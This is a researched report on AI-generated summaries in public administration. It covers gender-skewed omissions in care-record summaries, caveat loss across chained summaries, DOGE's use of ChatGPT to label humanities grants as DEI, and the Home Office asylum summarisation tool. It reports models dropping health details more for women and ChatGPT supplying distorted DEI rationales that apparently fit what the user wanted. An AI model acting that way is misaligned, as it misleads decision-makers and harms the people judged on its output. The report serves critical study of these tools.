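Such small changes can matter a great deal in an inspection report. Suppose the inspector of the care home wrote that "on the rotas I was given, night staffing was adequate in March". A summary that reads "night staffing is adequate" omits the month and the source of the evidence, and turns a statement about some paperwork into one about the home. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that such unquantified statements can lead readers to overgeneralise, especially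 when different audiences interpret them differently. The inspector might read "is adequate" as shorthand for what he saw on the rotas, while the head of inspections takes it as a fact about every night of the year.

### What a model drops from a care record

Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, found a way to detect omissions without deciding what a good summary should contain. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), he took real records from a London local authority, in which social workers had described the needs of 617 older people. He made a second version of each record that changed only the person's gender, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith with the same illnesses and the same flat.

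He then had four models summarise both versions at six lengths. Since the two records contained the same facts, a health problem that appeared in only one of the summaries had either been left out of the other or been made up.

Summaries by Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, showed no significant differences between men and women. Those by Gemma, which Google released the same year, did differ significantly, with about 5 percent more words about physical health and about 8 percent more about mental health for men than for women. Gemma described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 referred to men.

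The average differences are modest, but some pairs of summaries differ sharply. In one, the man had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the identical record had "subsequent health complications". In another, an 84-year-old man had a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, while the woman was "independent" despite her limitations. Rickman chose these pairs to illustrate the differences, so they are not typical.

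Gemma also began summaries about women more often than those about men by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in its summaries about women and 2,726 times in those about men. In a very short summary, such an opening may take up space that could have gone to a diagnosis.

Rickman searched for 54 medical terms in the summaries and the original records to find out whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men or leaving them out for women. Across all four models and 29,616 summaries, he found 18 cases, or about one per 1,600 summaries, of a diagnosis that was not in the record. The differences between the summaries for men and women therefore came mainly from omission.

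This is about as close as a test of summaries gets to a supervisor's situation, because the records were real government documents of the kind care managers use to decide how urgently someone needs help. A manager who read only the two summaries of the hospital patient would have good reason to visit the man first. Checking the woman's summary against her record for false statements wouldn't reveal the problem, because "health complications" is true.

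However, Rickman measured the wording of the summaries rather than decisions based on them, and he notes that a visit should correct some first impressions. His models were small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card, and each record was at most 500 words long. His method also detects only unequal omissions. If a model dropped the same warning about Mr Smith and Mrs Smith, the two summaries would match and the test would not detect the omission.

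The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 suggests that the bias was avoidable. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* (2026) attributes the bias to one model's training choices and argues that choosing a model is "itself a clinical decision". This puts responsibility on whoever buys the software, because a care manager who sees only one summary per person has nothing to compare it with.

### Which failures have shrunk

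In some recent tests, AI summaries were as good as those written by experts. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) compared AI and expert summaries of a medical consensus about rehabilitation after injuries to the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. Ratings of the AI summaries were generally high and did not differ significantly from those of the experts' summaries. The paper also cites earlier work by Van Veen and colleagues, in which doctors who did not know the source often preferred GPT-4's clinical summaries to those of medical experts, judging them more complete, correct and concise.

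This differs greatly from the Australian result of 35 points against 61, but the comparison is loose because the documents and tasks were different. A consensus statement already consists of conclusions that experts have agreed on and worded carefully. The Australian submissions were arguments by firms with something to gain, and a summariser had to work out what each firm was really asking for. An inspector's report falls in between. Finding no significant difference on one document also doesn't prove that there is none.

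Outright invention has probably declined the most. The Australian assessors found it repeatedly, whereas Rickman found almost no invented diagnoses among those he searched for, even with small models from 2024. He didn't look for invented events or quotations, so the true rate of invention was probably higher than his figure.

Overgeneralisation had not clearly shrunk by March 2025, when Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests. It varied so much between models that an office could have reduced it considerably by switching products. All of those models are now out of date, and their successors may be better or worse. The results are still a reason to test a new model for overgeneralisation before relying on it, since several upgrades available at the time made the problem worse.

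Omissions are the hardest part of a summary to judge. Any summary of a 40-page report has to leave out most of it, so a better model can only make better choices about what to keep. Those choices should depend on what the reader needs, and the model often has little information about that.

Peters and Chin-Yee say their results challenge the finding that AI summaries are better than those of experts. Both could be right, because raters can prefer a summary that doesn't state the source's conclusions faithfully. A summary with fewer qualifications is shorter and easier to read, and a rater who is not looking for a particular caveat may not notice that it is missing.

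### Comprehension with a summary alongside the text

Most experiments give readers a summary as well as the source, and the results are often good. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues on learning from videos. People who also received an AI-generated summary or mind map did better on a test straight afterwards than people who received neither. Morita and colleagues found that AI summaries improved scores on questions about a digital story, and that picture summaries helped most.

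In *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer* (Profeti and Pinzauti, 2026), two master's students at the Politecnico di Milano, with an adviser at Tsinghua University in Beijing, looked more closely at when a summary helps. They asked 36 Chinese-speaking adults to read three articles of about 1,300 words each, on urban heat, gene editing and the semiconductor industry. Twelve read the articles without summaries. The other 24 also got an AI summary of about 250 words for each article, which they saw before reading one article, while reading another and after reading the third. Half of these 24 got their summaries as paragraphs and half as bullet points.

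Profeti and Pinzauti deliberately left 15 to 20 percent of each article's information out of the summary and planted two false statements in it. Afterwards, participants wrote down what they remembered and answered 14 multiple-choice questions per article, with a cash bonus for correct answers.

People with a summary answered 59.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 51.0 percent for those without. Most of the benefit came from seeing the summary first:

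| When readers saw the summary | All questions | Questions the summary covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before the article | 69.9% | 83.3% |
| During the article | 53.3% | 56.8% |
| After the article | 56.2% | 64.1% |

Seeing the summary first helped people learn what was in it. The timing made no meaningful difference to how well they answered questions that only the article could answer, although people who saw the summary first spent about a minute less on the article.

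For the head of inspections, this is a decent argument for reading the summary before the report. It is consistent with the worry, raised by the experiments on automated advice, that a supervisor who starts with the summary will form her first view from it. Reading the summary first helps her find the points it covers when she reads the report, but it doesn't help her learn what the summary leaves out. If she never opens the report, she learns nothing about those omissions. Participants also reported more trust in the AI, and more dependence on it, when they saw the summary first than when they saw it last.

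Two questions about each article included a wrong answer taken from the false statements planted in the summary. Readers of the paragraph version chose these answers 29 percent of the time, and readers of the bullet points 53 percent, although all of them had also read the article. Profeti and Pinzauti suggest that a claim in a separate bullet point loses its connection to the surrounding text, so readers later forget where they got it.

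The odds of accepting a falsehood were about six times as high with bullet points. This estimate rests on 12 people in each group, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 21.5 times. The result deserves a larger experiment because office tools often produce bullet points.

### Recall and confidence

Multiple-choice questions only require people to recognise the right answer, but a supervisor in front of a committee has to explain the report from memory. Profeti and Pinzauti tested this ability with the written recall task, which they scored from 0 to 10 for accuracy and structure. People with a summary averaged 5.5 and people without one averaged 5.4. Timing made no difference either. The summary helped people recognise facts but did not help them reconstruct what they had read.

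People with a summary rated their confidence in their recall at 4.25 on a seven-point scale, barely above the 4.08 of those without one. Critics often fear that fluent AI text makes readers too sure of themselves, and Profeti and Pinzauti had predicted higher confidence with a summary, but they found no difference in overconfidence. With so few participants, they could have missed a small effect. People who have read the whole article also have a fairly good idea of how much of it they have forgotten, while people who have read only the summary do not.

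How engaged people feel may be a poor guide to how much they learn. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than students who used traditional study methods, but then did worse on a test. In another study, people who researched a topic with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than those who used a search engine, but appeared to explore it in less depth.

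### Reading only the AI's version

The largest set of experiments more closely resembles the situation of a supervisor who reads only the AI's text. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web* (2025). Participants learned about a topic either from a language model's synthesis or from ordinary web links. They then wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

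The people who had used the language model came away with shallower knowledge. To test whether this was simply because they had received less information, Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts in some experiments. The difference remained, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Melumad and Yun measured depth in several ways, including participants' own reports, human judges and text-analysis software. They think the knowledge was shallower because a synthesis spares people the work of finding sources and fitting them together, and people learn by doing that work.

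infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 evaluators read the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They rated the advice based on AI as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than the advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it. Officials often have to pass on what they read. The head of inspections may have to brief a director about the care home, and the director may find the briefing thin even if everything in it is correct.

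The participants had less reason to try hard than an official does. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that they were paid the same however good their advice was, and that the early experiments used hypothetical situations. But the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to the participants personally.

A web search also differs from a report in that the searcher has to choose among sources and reconcile them, whereas the inspector has already done that for his reader. If Melumad and Yun are right about the cause, a supervisor who reads a summary instead of the report loses less than someone who reads one instead of searching, because reading a finished report involves less of that work. But she probably still loses the chance to follow the inspector's reasoning and consider whether she would have drawn the same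 conclusion.

None of these experiments directly compares officials who read a full report with officials who read only an AI summary of it. The Milan participants always had the article, and Melumad and Yun's participants had no specific report that a summary could replace. Researchers could easily test this by giving half of a group of managers the report and the other half the summary, then asking all of them what the evidence was and whether the report's author had done a good job.

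### An illustration: three summaries in a row

Reports in government often pass through several levels, and each level may shorten what it receives. Suppose the inspector's report on the care home contains 100 caveats. The head of inspections reads an AI summary that keeps 80 of them. She sends that summary to her director, whose own AI tool summarises it again and keeps 80 percent of what is left, or 64. The minister's office does the same, and about 51 reach the minister:

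0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The 80 percent figure is an assumption for this example, and no experiment described here measured such a rate. The same arithmetic applies to human aides.

Nobody in this chain would notice that half the caveats had disappeared, even if each level compared its summary with the document it received. The minister's office would find 51 of the director's 64 caveats, or 80 percent, which would seem acceptable. Every other level would get the same result. For 80 of the original 100 caveats to reach the minister, each level would have to keep about 93 percent.

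A real chain could lose fewer caveats, because those that survive the first summary may be the most prominent, which the next model is also likely to keep. In the extreme case, all the losses would occur at the first level and 80 caveats would reach the minister. A director who knows the home might also put a missing warning back. But a minister's summary is usually much shorter than a manager's, so the later levels may have to cut more. The total also doesn't measure importance. The 51 caveats that remain could include everything the minister needs, or the missing night visit could have been among the first 20 lost.

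Distortions spread differently, because a single mistake can carry through every later summary. If the first summary turns "adequate on the rotas I was given" into "adequate", the next two can repeat it accurately and still pass the error on.

Published research can contain the same kind of error. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* summarizes Rickman's experiment in a few sentences and says that Gemma softened a woman's cognitive decline and fracture risk into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety". But in Rickman's word counts it was BART, an older model, that used "emotional" more often for women, and BART used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women. The summary seems to have mixed up the two models and part of a result. It gets the main finding right, but a reader would have to check the original paper to find the mistake.

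## Staff and grants judged from short AI readings in US agencies

In two episodes in 2025, US officials had far less material to go on than a 40-page inspector's report summarised by AI. The government asked its employees to account for a week's work in about five lines, and news organisations reported that a language model would read the replies. It also cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, many of them after ChatGPT had answered a single question about a short description of each project. Both episodes involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that President Trump created in January 2025 and Elon Musk led.

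### The "five things" email

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) emailed executive branch employees. It asked them to reply by the end of Monday with about five bullet points on what they had accomplished the week before, and to copy their managers. It told them not to send classified information, links or attachments.

Musk had announced the email on X and added that "Failure to respond will be taken as a resignation", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI will assess controversial email sent by Elon Musk asking government workers* (2025). The email itself contained no such threat. Firing people for not replying would have gone against OPM's recent guidance, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM sends “What did you do last week?” email*. On the day of the deadline, OPM's acting director set out the official procedure in *Guidance on Government-wide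 email What did you do last week?* (Ezell, 2025). Employees were to send their replies to their agency's leadership and copy OPM, and agencies were to review the replies and evaluate any failures to reply. A second email on February 28 made the request weekly.

According to NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, three unnamed people with knowledge of the system told NBC that federal workers' replies would go into a language model, which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". The Daily Beast's *Musk May Let AI Decide Federal Workers' Fate* pointed out that it was unclear whether people would also review the replies or make the final decisions about jobs.

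Trump and Musk described a cruder purpose in public. Trump said that anyone who didn't reply might not exist or might not be working, and Musk hoped to remove people who weren't real from the payroll, according to the Washington Examiner's *OPM ends mandated 'five things' email started by Musk*. Someone could check for that by counting the replies without reading them. DOGE could still have used the same replies for something else later, so this doesn't disprove NBC's report. According to Straight Arrow News' *White House ends Musk, DOGE demand that federal workers justify their jobs*, DOGE staff said they might keep the replies as data for layoff decisions, while some employees had "zero idea" what happened to their replies.

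It is still uncertain whether AI was ever used to read the replies. The best evidence against a working AI system comes from Scott Kupor, who took over OPM in July 2025. He called the processing of the emails "very manual" and "not efficient", according to KSL's *Trump administration formally axes Elon Musk's 'five things' email*. He said this months after the exercise began, so his remark doesn't rule out an early trial or a system elsewhere in government.

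OPM ended the exercise in August. CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees* reports Kupor's explanation that managers are accountable for staying informed about their teams' work and already have many other ways to do so. FedScoop reported that OPM would instead support performance management within each agency.

### What a reader can learn from five lines

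An emailed reply shows that somebody can open the account and describe a week's work. If it names projects, it also shows roughly what the person does. Asking for one is a reasonable first check for employees who don't exist, although someone collecting a fake employee's salary could presumably reply too.

If the care home inspector had to reply to OPM, he might write that he visited a home, interviewed nine staff, checked the rotas, drafted a report and attended a training day. A more careful colleague who went back at night to count the staff could send almost the same list. OPM had banned links and attachments, so a reader could not get from the list to the report itself.

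It is even harder to tell from the list whether the government needs an inspector, because that depends on what the law requires the agency to do, how many other people do the same work and what would happen if nobody did it. An inspection that finds nothing wrong can look like a wasted day. The list also covers only one week, and many jobs have busy and quiet seasons.

His manager could supply much of this from memory. She would know that a quiet week followed a hard one, and she might notice that an important task was missing from the list. A language model given only the five lines lacks this context, and so does a distant official who reads its verdict. A model with access to the agency's records could do better, but the five lines would then add little.

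Employees who suspect that a machine will read their reply have a reason to write for the machine. They can call everything "mission-critical", or ask a chatbot to write the reply that way. A weekly list can still be a good idea between an employee and a manager. According to the Washington Examiner, most federal workers described the request as reasonable, although nearly 40 percent disagreed.

### From grant description to cancellation

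The evidence on the humanities grants is far better because the people involved had to testify. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders sued DOGE and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that had awarded the grants. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI. After the judge ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more, which revealed ChatGPT's role.

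The plaintiffs submitted this evidence to the court on March 6, 2026, in the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The American Historical Association told its members in *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) that the filing drew on internal records and depositions, which are interviews under oath. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on May 7, and her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) is the fullest account of what happened.

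NEH normally reads applications closely. Panels of outside experts assess them, staff make recommendations, a council that includes 26 private citizens advises, and the chair decides. Chairs have accepted the council's recommendation more than 90 percent of the time. Chairs rely on other people's reading, as a minister relies on a digest, but those people have read the applications.

In early 2025, executive orders directed agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and what the orders called "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) then began the review that ended in the grant cancellations. They rated each grant awarded since January 2021 by its connection to these subjects, as high, medium, low or not applicable. A rating did not by itself cancel a grant. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, testified that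 the purpose of the ratings was to find grants that the agency might terminate.

Two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on March 12 and received the staff's spreadsheet the next day. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

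Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He entered descriptions from the spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, all in less than 120 characters, or about 20 words. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The sheet with the answers has more than 1,100 rows.

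The prompt made a yes likely by asking whether a project related "at all" to diversity. Nearly every humanities project does, since the humanities are the study of human cultures. Fox also asked for the verdict before the reason. A language model writes one token at a time, so an answer that starts with "Yes" will probably go on to defend that verdict. This is less of a problem when the model first works through the question in notes. A twenty-word answer also leaves little room to express doubt or to say how closely a project relates to diversity.

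McMahon lists some of the answers that followed:

| What the grant was for | Part of ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
| A complete edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| A whaling museum's new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton | "create an inclusive and impactful experience" |
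| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" |

She chose these examples because they are absurd, so they can't show how often ChatGPT was wrong. She accepts that in other answers ChatGPT identified subjects that people commonly discuss as DEI, such as the Colfax Massacre, the topic of one documentary, which was mass violence against Black Americans during Reconstruction.

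The answers in the table distort the descriptions more than they invent facts, so nearly all of them would have passed a check for invented facts. The whaling museum, for example, did promise an "inclusive" experience, but it meant one that suits many kinds of visitor. McMahon mentions ChatGPT's "hallucinatory propensities" and suspects that it supplied reasons because it had inferred that Fox wanted them. That is plausible, but the question was vague and set a low threshold, which is enough to explain most of the answers.

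Fox merged the answers with the staff's ratings into spreadsheets with a yes-or-no column for DEI and another headed "DEI Rationale". He sent the final lists to McDonald, who testified that he did not know ChatGPT had been involved and did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the purpose. The lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

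Before the grant holders heard anything, each application had been reduced to a description, then to a sentence, and finally to a "yes." The letters sent to them between April 1 and April 3 left out even the "yes." One version stated that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that exceptional circumstances ruled out the usual notice. A scholar could not tell from this letter that ChatGPT had misunderstood the project.

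### How much ChatGPT decided

According to McMahon, DOGE terminated 1,057 grants solely because this process had linked them to DEI. It also cancelled several hundred grants without that label, on the grounds that the previous administration had awarded them. Only about 40 grants survived, so a "No" from ChatGPT offered little protection. Many of the 1,057 might therefore have lost their funding even without ChatGPT, though for a different stated reason.

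The case is a poor example of automation bias. Fox's behaviour looks more like selective adherence, since ChatGPT's answers matched what he already believed. He testified that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant "may relate to DEI", and he agreed with its answers when lawyers later showed them to him. When asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

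ChatGPT's speed still mattered. Someone writing more than a thousand reasons by hand would have had to look at each project for at least a minute or two, and might have hesitated over the whale skeleton. ChatGPT made even that brief look unnecessary. It also made a nearly wholesale decision seem like a case-by-case review.

### Who had read what, and who signed

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had read each grant's description, size and unspent balance. Asked whether they had reviewed applications or other external sources, he said, "We did not." They also had not looked at the projects' websites or at anything NEH staff wrote when first assessing the applications. He still considered the spreadsheet entry "a thorough description of what the grant is related to".

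A person, not ChatGPT, made the final decision. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

McDonald objected in an April 1 email to Fox, writing that where the rationale itself showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the grant, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE drafted the cancellation notices and sent them from an address outside NEH, with "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom. McDonald had allowed the use of his name but testified that he had not typed the signature.

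He later said under oath that he "was the final decider", but he could not explain why a grant for the *Encyclopedia Virginia* had survived when similar ones had not. Lawyers also showed him the rationale for a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, which ChatGPT had linked to "inclusivity", and he agreed that the rationale mischaracterised the grant.

This is a clear example of an accountability gap. Fox and Cavanaugh could describe how they had made the lists but had no legal power to cancel a grant, while McDonald had a legal role but could not explain the choices. Other NEH officials disowned the choices, and the head of the agency's research division told grant holders that "this was not an agency decision".

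Unlike the head of inspections, McDonald noticed problems, but the people with the real power overruled him. Reading more would not have given him that power. His deposition does suggest that finding a bad answer can take very little reading, since the lawyers only had to put a rationale next to the description it came from.

### What the court decided

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by penalising projects for their perceived viewpoints and association with the Biden administration. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. And DOGE had acted without authority from Congress. She held that McDonald's name on the letters was "simply a fig leaf" and did not make the decision his.

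The government had suggested that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, which resembles the "computer did it" defence that Canter, the Pentagon planner, fears agencies will learn to use. She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She compared the government to a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for fictitious cases in a brief.

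She did not bar officials from using AI to review grants. Her reasoning on free speech would apply equally if experts had read every application in full and cancelled the same projects for the same reasons. She wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the label itself led to the cancellation. The staff's own ratings, which were made by people, were also part of the violation.

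The plaintiffs had also argued that canceling grants en masse without considering each one was arbitrary. That argument applies most closely to a supervisor who approves work from a summary, because it concerns how much an official has to consider before deciding. McMahon did not rule on it because she declined jurisdiction over the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to give reasoned explanations.

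PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) put the value of the cancelled grants at more than $100 million. The ruling orders the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and bars it from redirecting the money on the basis of the cancellations, but does not itself require immediate payment. The government appealed on July 6, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On August 5 the court ordered 2.5 percent of the funds held back for possible lawyers' fees, instead of the 15 percent the plaintiffs requested. The case was continuing in late August.

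### AI in appraisals and promotions

If managers are accountable for knowing what their teams do, as Kupor says, they have to turn that knowledge into appraisals, which promotion boards may later rely on to decide who is promoted. An AI tool could draft an appraisal from a year's records, summarise a candidate's file for a board, or remove weak candidates before the board meets.

There is little evidence on how any of these uses changes ratings in public bodies, including armed forces. The weekly emails were not an appraisal, and the NEH lists rated projects, not employees. The closest measured result is from the Dutch experiment in which civil servants judged teachers, but it did not test whether an algorithm's predictions make ratings fairer or more accurate.

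The argument for using AI is partly that appraisals can be poor without it, as the Army's late and copied evaluations show. A promotion board that spends three minutes on each of 600 files has 30 hours of reading, and the last file is unlikely to get the same attention as the first. With an AI tool, the board can apply the same questions to every file.

It can also use more of the record. At the end of the year, the head of inspections probably remembers her inspector's last few reports best. An AI tool could search all 24 and find nine in which he judged staffing from rotas that a manager had given him. If it listed the pages, she could check them herself and see a pattern she might have missed when reading the reports months apart.

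For the humanities grants, Fox put the same question to ChatGPT more than a thousand times, but the question did not define what he was looking for, so the grants were not judged by a consistent standard. A board that asks a tool to find "leadership potential" could have the same problem. A tool's errors may also spread further than a human's, because a skewed tool can affect every appraisal in an agency, while one harsh supervisor can spoil a dozen.

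A supervisor would find such a skew as hard to see as the gender bias in the summaries of English care records. An agency could check for it by running Rickman's test on old appraisal files.

"Fuller use of records" also favours people whose work leaves records. An inspector who talks a colleague out of a mistake over lunch may do more good than one who writes a long memo, but the tool can find only the memo. A manager who works with both inspectors might know which one did more good. As more employees use AI to describe their own achievements, polished descriptions will become a weaker sign of good work.

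Screening carries the greatest risk, because nobody may read the rejected files. Suppose 1,000 officers compete for promotion and an AI tool removes 400 before the board meets. If four of the 400 deserved promotion, the board would not find out. The only mistakes it would see are the weak candidates the tool let through, so it might conclude that the tool was too generous.

The board could order a dip sample, a small selection of cases that someone checks in full. But a random sample of 50 of the 400 rejected files would have only about a 41 percent chance of including any of the four. The board would have the same problem if a human clerk screened the files by a simple rule, although a rejected officer could at least ask what the rule was.

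Errors in an AI-drafted appraisal are easier to correct, provided the supervisor knows the employee and has time to edit. She may recognise that "handles complaints well" is based on one complaint in March. The employee can also read the appraisal and has a reason to point out what is missing, so he is more likely to catch omissions than most readers of an AI summary. European law treats AI that evaluates workers as high-risk, whichever of these tasks it performs.

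## Asylum interviews and barring referrals summarised for British caseworkers

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives its caseworkers AI summaries of asylum interviews. A caseworker decides a claim, whereas the head of inspections approves a subordinate's report. The tool is still the best-documented comparison, because the caseworker also gets a short version of a long document and must then make a decision and defend it. The Home Office tested the tool against a comparison group and published the results, and campaigners and members of Parliament have since obtained figures on its performance in daily use.

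### From interview to decision

A caseworker interviews the claimant about what happened to them and why they fear going back. The interview usually lasts about two hours, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript into a short summary. The caseworker who decides the claim reads the summary and should also read the transcript and the other evidence. The caseworker then compares the account with official information about the claimant's country and writes a decision.

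The tool runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, investigated the tool for six months and wants the Home Office to suspend it. Its earlier article *Automating the hostile environment* names Methods Analytics as the company that worked with the Home Office to develop the tool. The Home Office refuses to publish the prompt, so outsiders don't know what the model is instructed to include.

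Peters and Chin-Yee found that models including ChatGPT-4o, which is now old, turned limited findings into general ones. But an asylum interview is very different from a medical abstract, so their result is only a reason to check for the same fault in summaries of asylum interviews.

Caseworkers have a second tool, Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in each country. A caseworker who relied on both tools would be comparing an AI summary of what the claimant said with an AI summary of conditions in the country.

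Some caseworkers interviewed the claimant themselves and use the summary to refresh their memory. Others never met the claimant, so they are in much the same position as the head of inspections, who never visited the care home. Staff turnover probably makes the second group larger. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42 percent a year, typically after about 11 months.

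### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested the summaries in two offices, which it chose because they were available. The test had two eight-week phases. In the first, in May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not. In the second, in September and October, 45 had it and 15 did not. Caseworkers recorded details of each case they worked on, giving data on 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group.

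Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). That implies a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

The true time saving could be quite different. Caseworkers reported their own times, and they knew they were testing a tool meant to save time. With only 15 people in the comparison group in each phase, a few slow readers could have changed the average noticeably. The Home Office also doesn't explain how it decided who got the tool. It reports that both groups in its separate test of the policy search tool had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, but it doesn't report this for the summaries.

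Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office says it could reconsider this. Without references, a caseworker who doubts a sentence has to search up to 50 pages for its source.

The Home Office also surveyed the test group. After the first phase, 26 people replied, or 43 percent of those with the tool. After the second phase only six did, and the Home Office excluded their answers. It published percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

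| Answer | Share | People out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| The summary helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 |
| They would keep using the tool | 65% | 17 |
| The summary gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 |
| They were not fully confident in the summary | 23% | 6 |

The last figure has since been quoted without its sample size, an omission that can happen without a language model. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, gave Parliament the 23 percent in April 2026, and Open Rights Group refers to "23% of caseworkers". Both are repeating the views of about six people, collected nearly two years earlier.

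### Why the pilot could not test the caseworkers

Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before it reached a caseworker. They judged 9 percent inaccurate or incomplete and removed those summaries, and caseworkers handled the affected claims in the usual way.

Specialists took out the errors they could find before caseworkers saw the summaries, which was right in a trial with real claimants. But it meant the pilot could not show whether caseworkers catch errors. Skitka could study how students respond to a monitor's failures only because her monitor sometimes failed. The Home Office could have run a similar test safely by giving caseworkers closed cases with the faulty summaries left in and counting how many they noticed.

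The 23 minutes, the survey answers and the findings on quality are all based on the summaries left after specialists had removed roughly the worst tenth. If the faulty summaries came mostly from long or confusing interviews, the remaining cases may also have been slightly easier than those in the comparison group.

To see whether the tool affected decisions, the Home Office checked a dip sample from both groups and found that a similar proportion passed. It did not publish the proportions or the sample size. The assessors did not attribute any of the failed decisions to the tool, but they would have found it hard to do so. When a decision ignores an important fact, an assessor cannot easily tell whether the caseworker overlooked it in the transcript or never saw it because the summary left it out.

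The Home Office's quality assessments were not very reliable in the first place. Technical specialists assess caseworkers' decisions, and senior caseworkers then check the specialists' work. Tuckett reports that only 38 percent of these checks on decisions had a satisfactory result in the year to October 2025, which was still better than the year before, when the pilot took place.

The Home Office explored over-reliance only by asking users about it. None of the 11 people interviewed after the second phase felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. The Home Office adds that the summary could not have done so, because it does not replace any stage of the process. That describes the procedure, but people do not always follow procedures, even ones they know, as when the airline pilots shut down an engine after a false alert.

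The interviewees' answer also fits poorly with the survey, where most people said the summary helped them understand the case. If the summary shaped their first understanding of the claim, it could have influenced the decision, perhaps for the better, without their noticing.

### The rollout and the 203 checks

The Home Office published the evaluation in April 2025 and hoped AI would reduce delays and the cost of housing asylum seekers, according to the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a British immigration law site. The policy search tool went to all caseworkers that July, and the summaries followed in April 2026.

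Norris answered two parliamentary questions around that time. On April 20, in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), he was asked about error rates. He gave the pilot's figure of 9 percent and said the summarising tool was not yet in operational use. Eight days later, in a second reply titled *Asylum* (2026), he said it had become operational on April 27. Asked how the department would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, he said that caseworkers had to read all the evidence and that the quality of interviews and decisions was regularly checked. He did not mention any check on a summary before a caseworker saw it. The arrangements for feedback on the new tool were still "being set out".

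Freedom of information replies show that specialists later checked a sample of 203 summaries between April and July, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI and is strongly critical of the tool, quotes the replies at length in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026).

That leaves 19 summaries that neither passed nor failed. The Home Office gives a second review to any summary that fails or is flagged, so these 19 were probably flagged. If so, 64 summaries qualified for a second review. Specialists had reviewed 56 of them and failed 30, and the other eight may still have been waiting.

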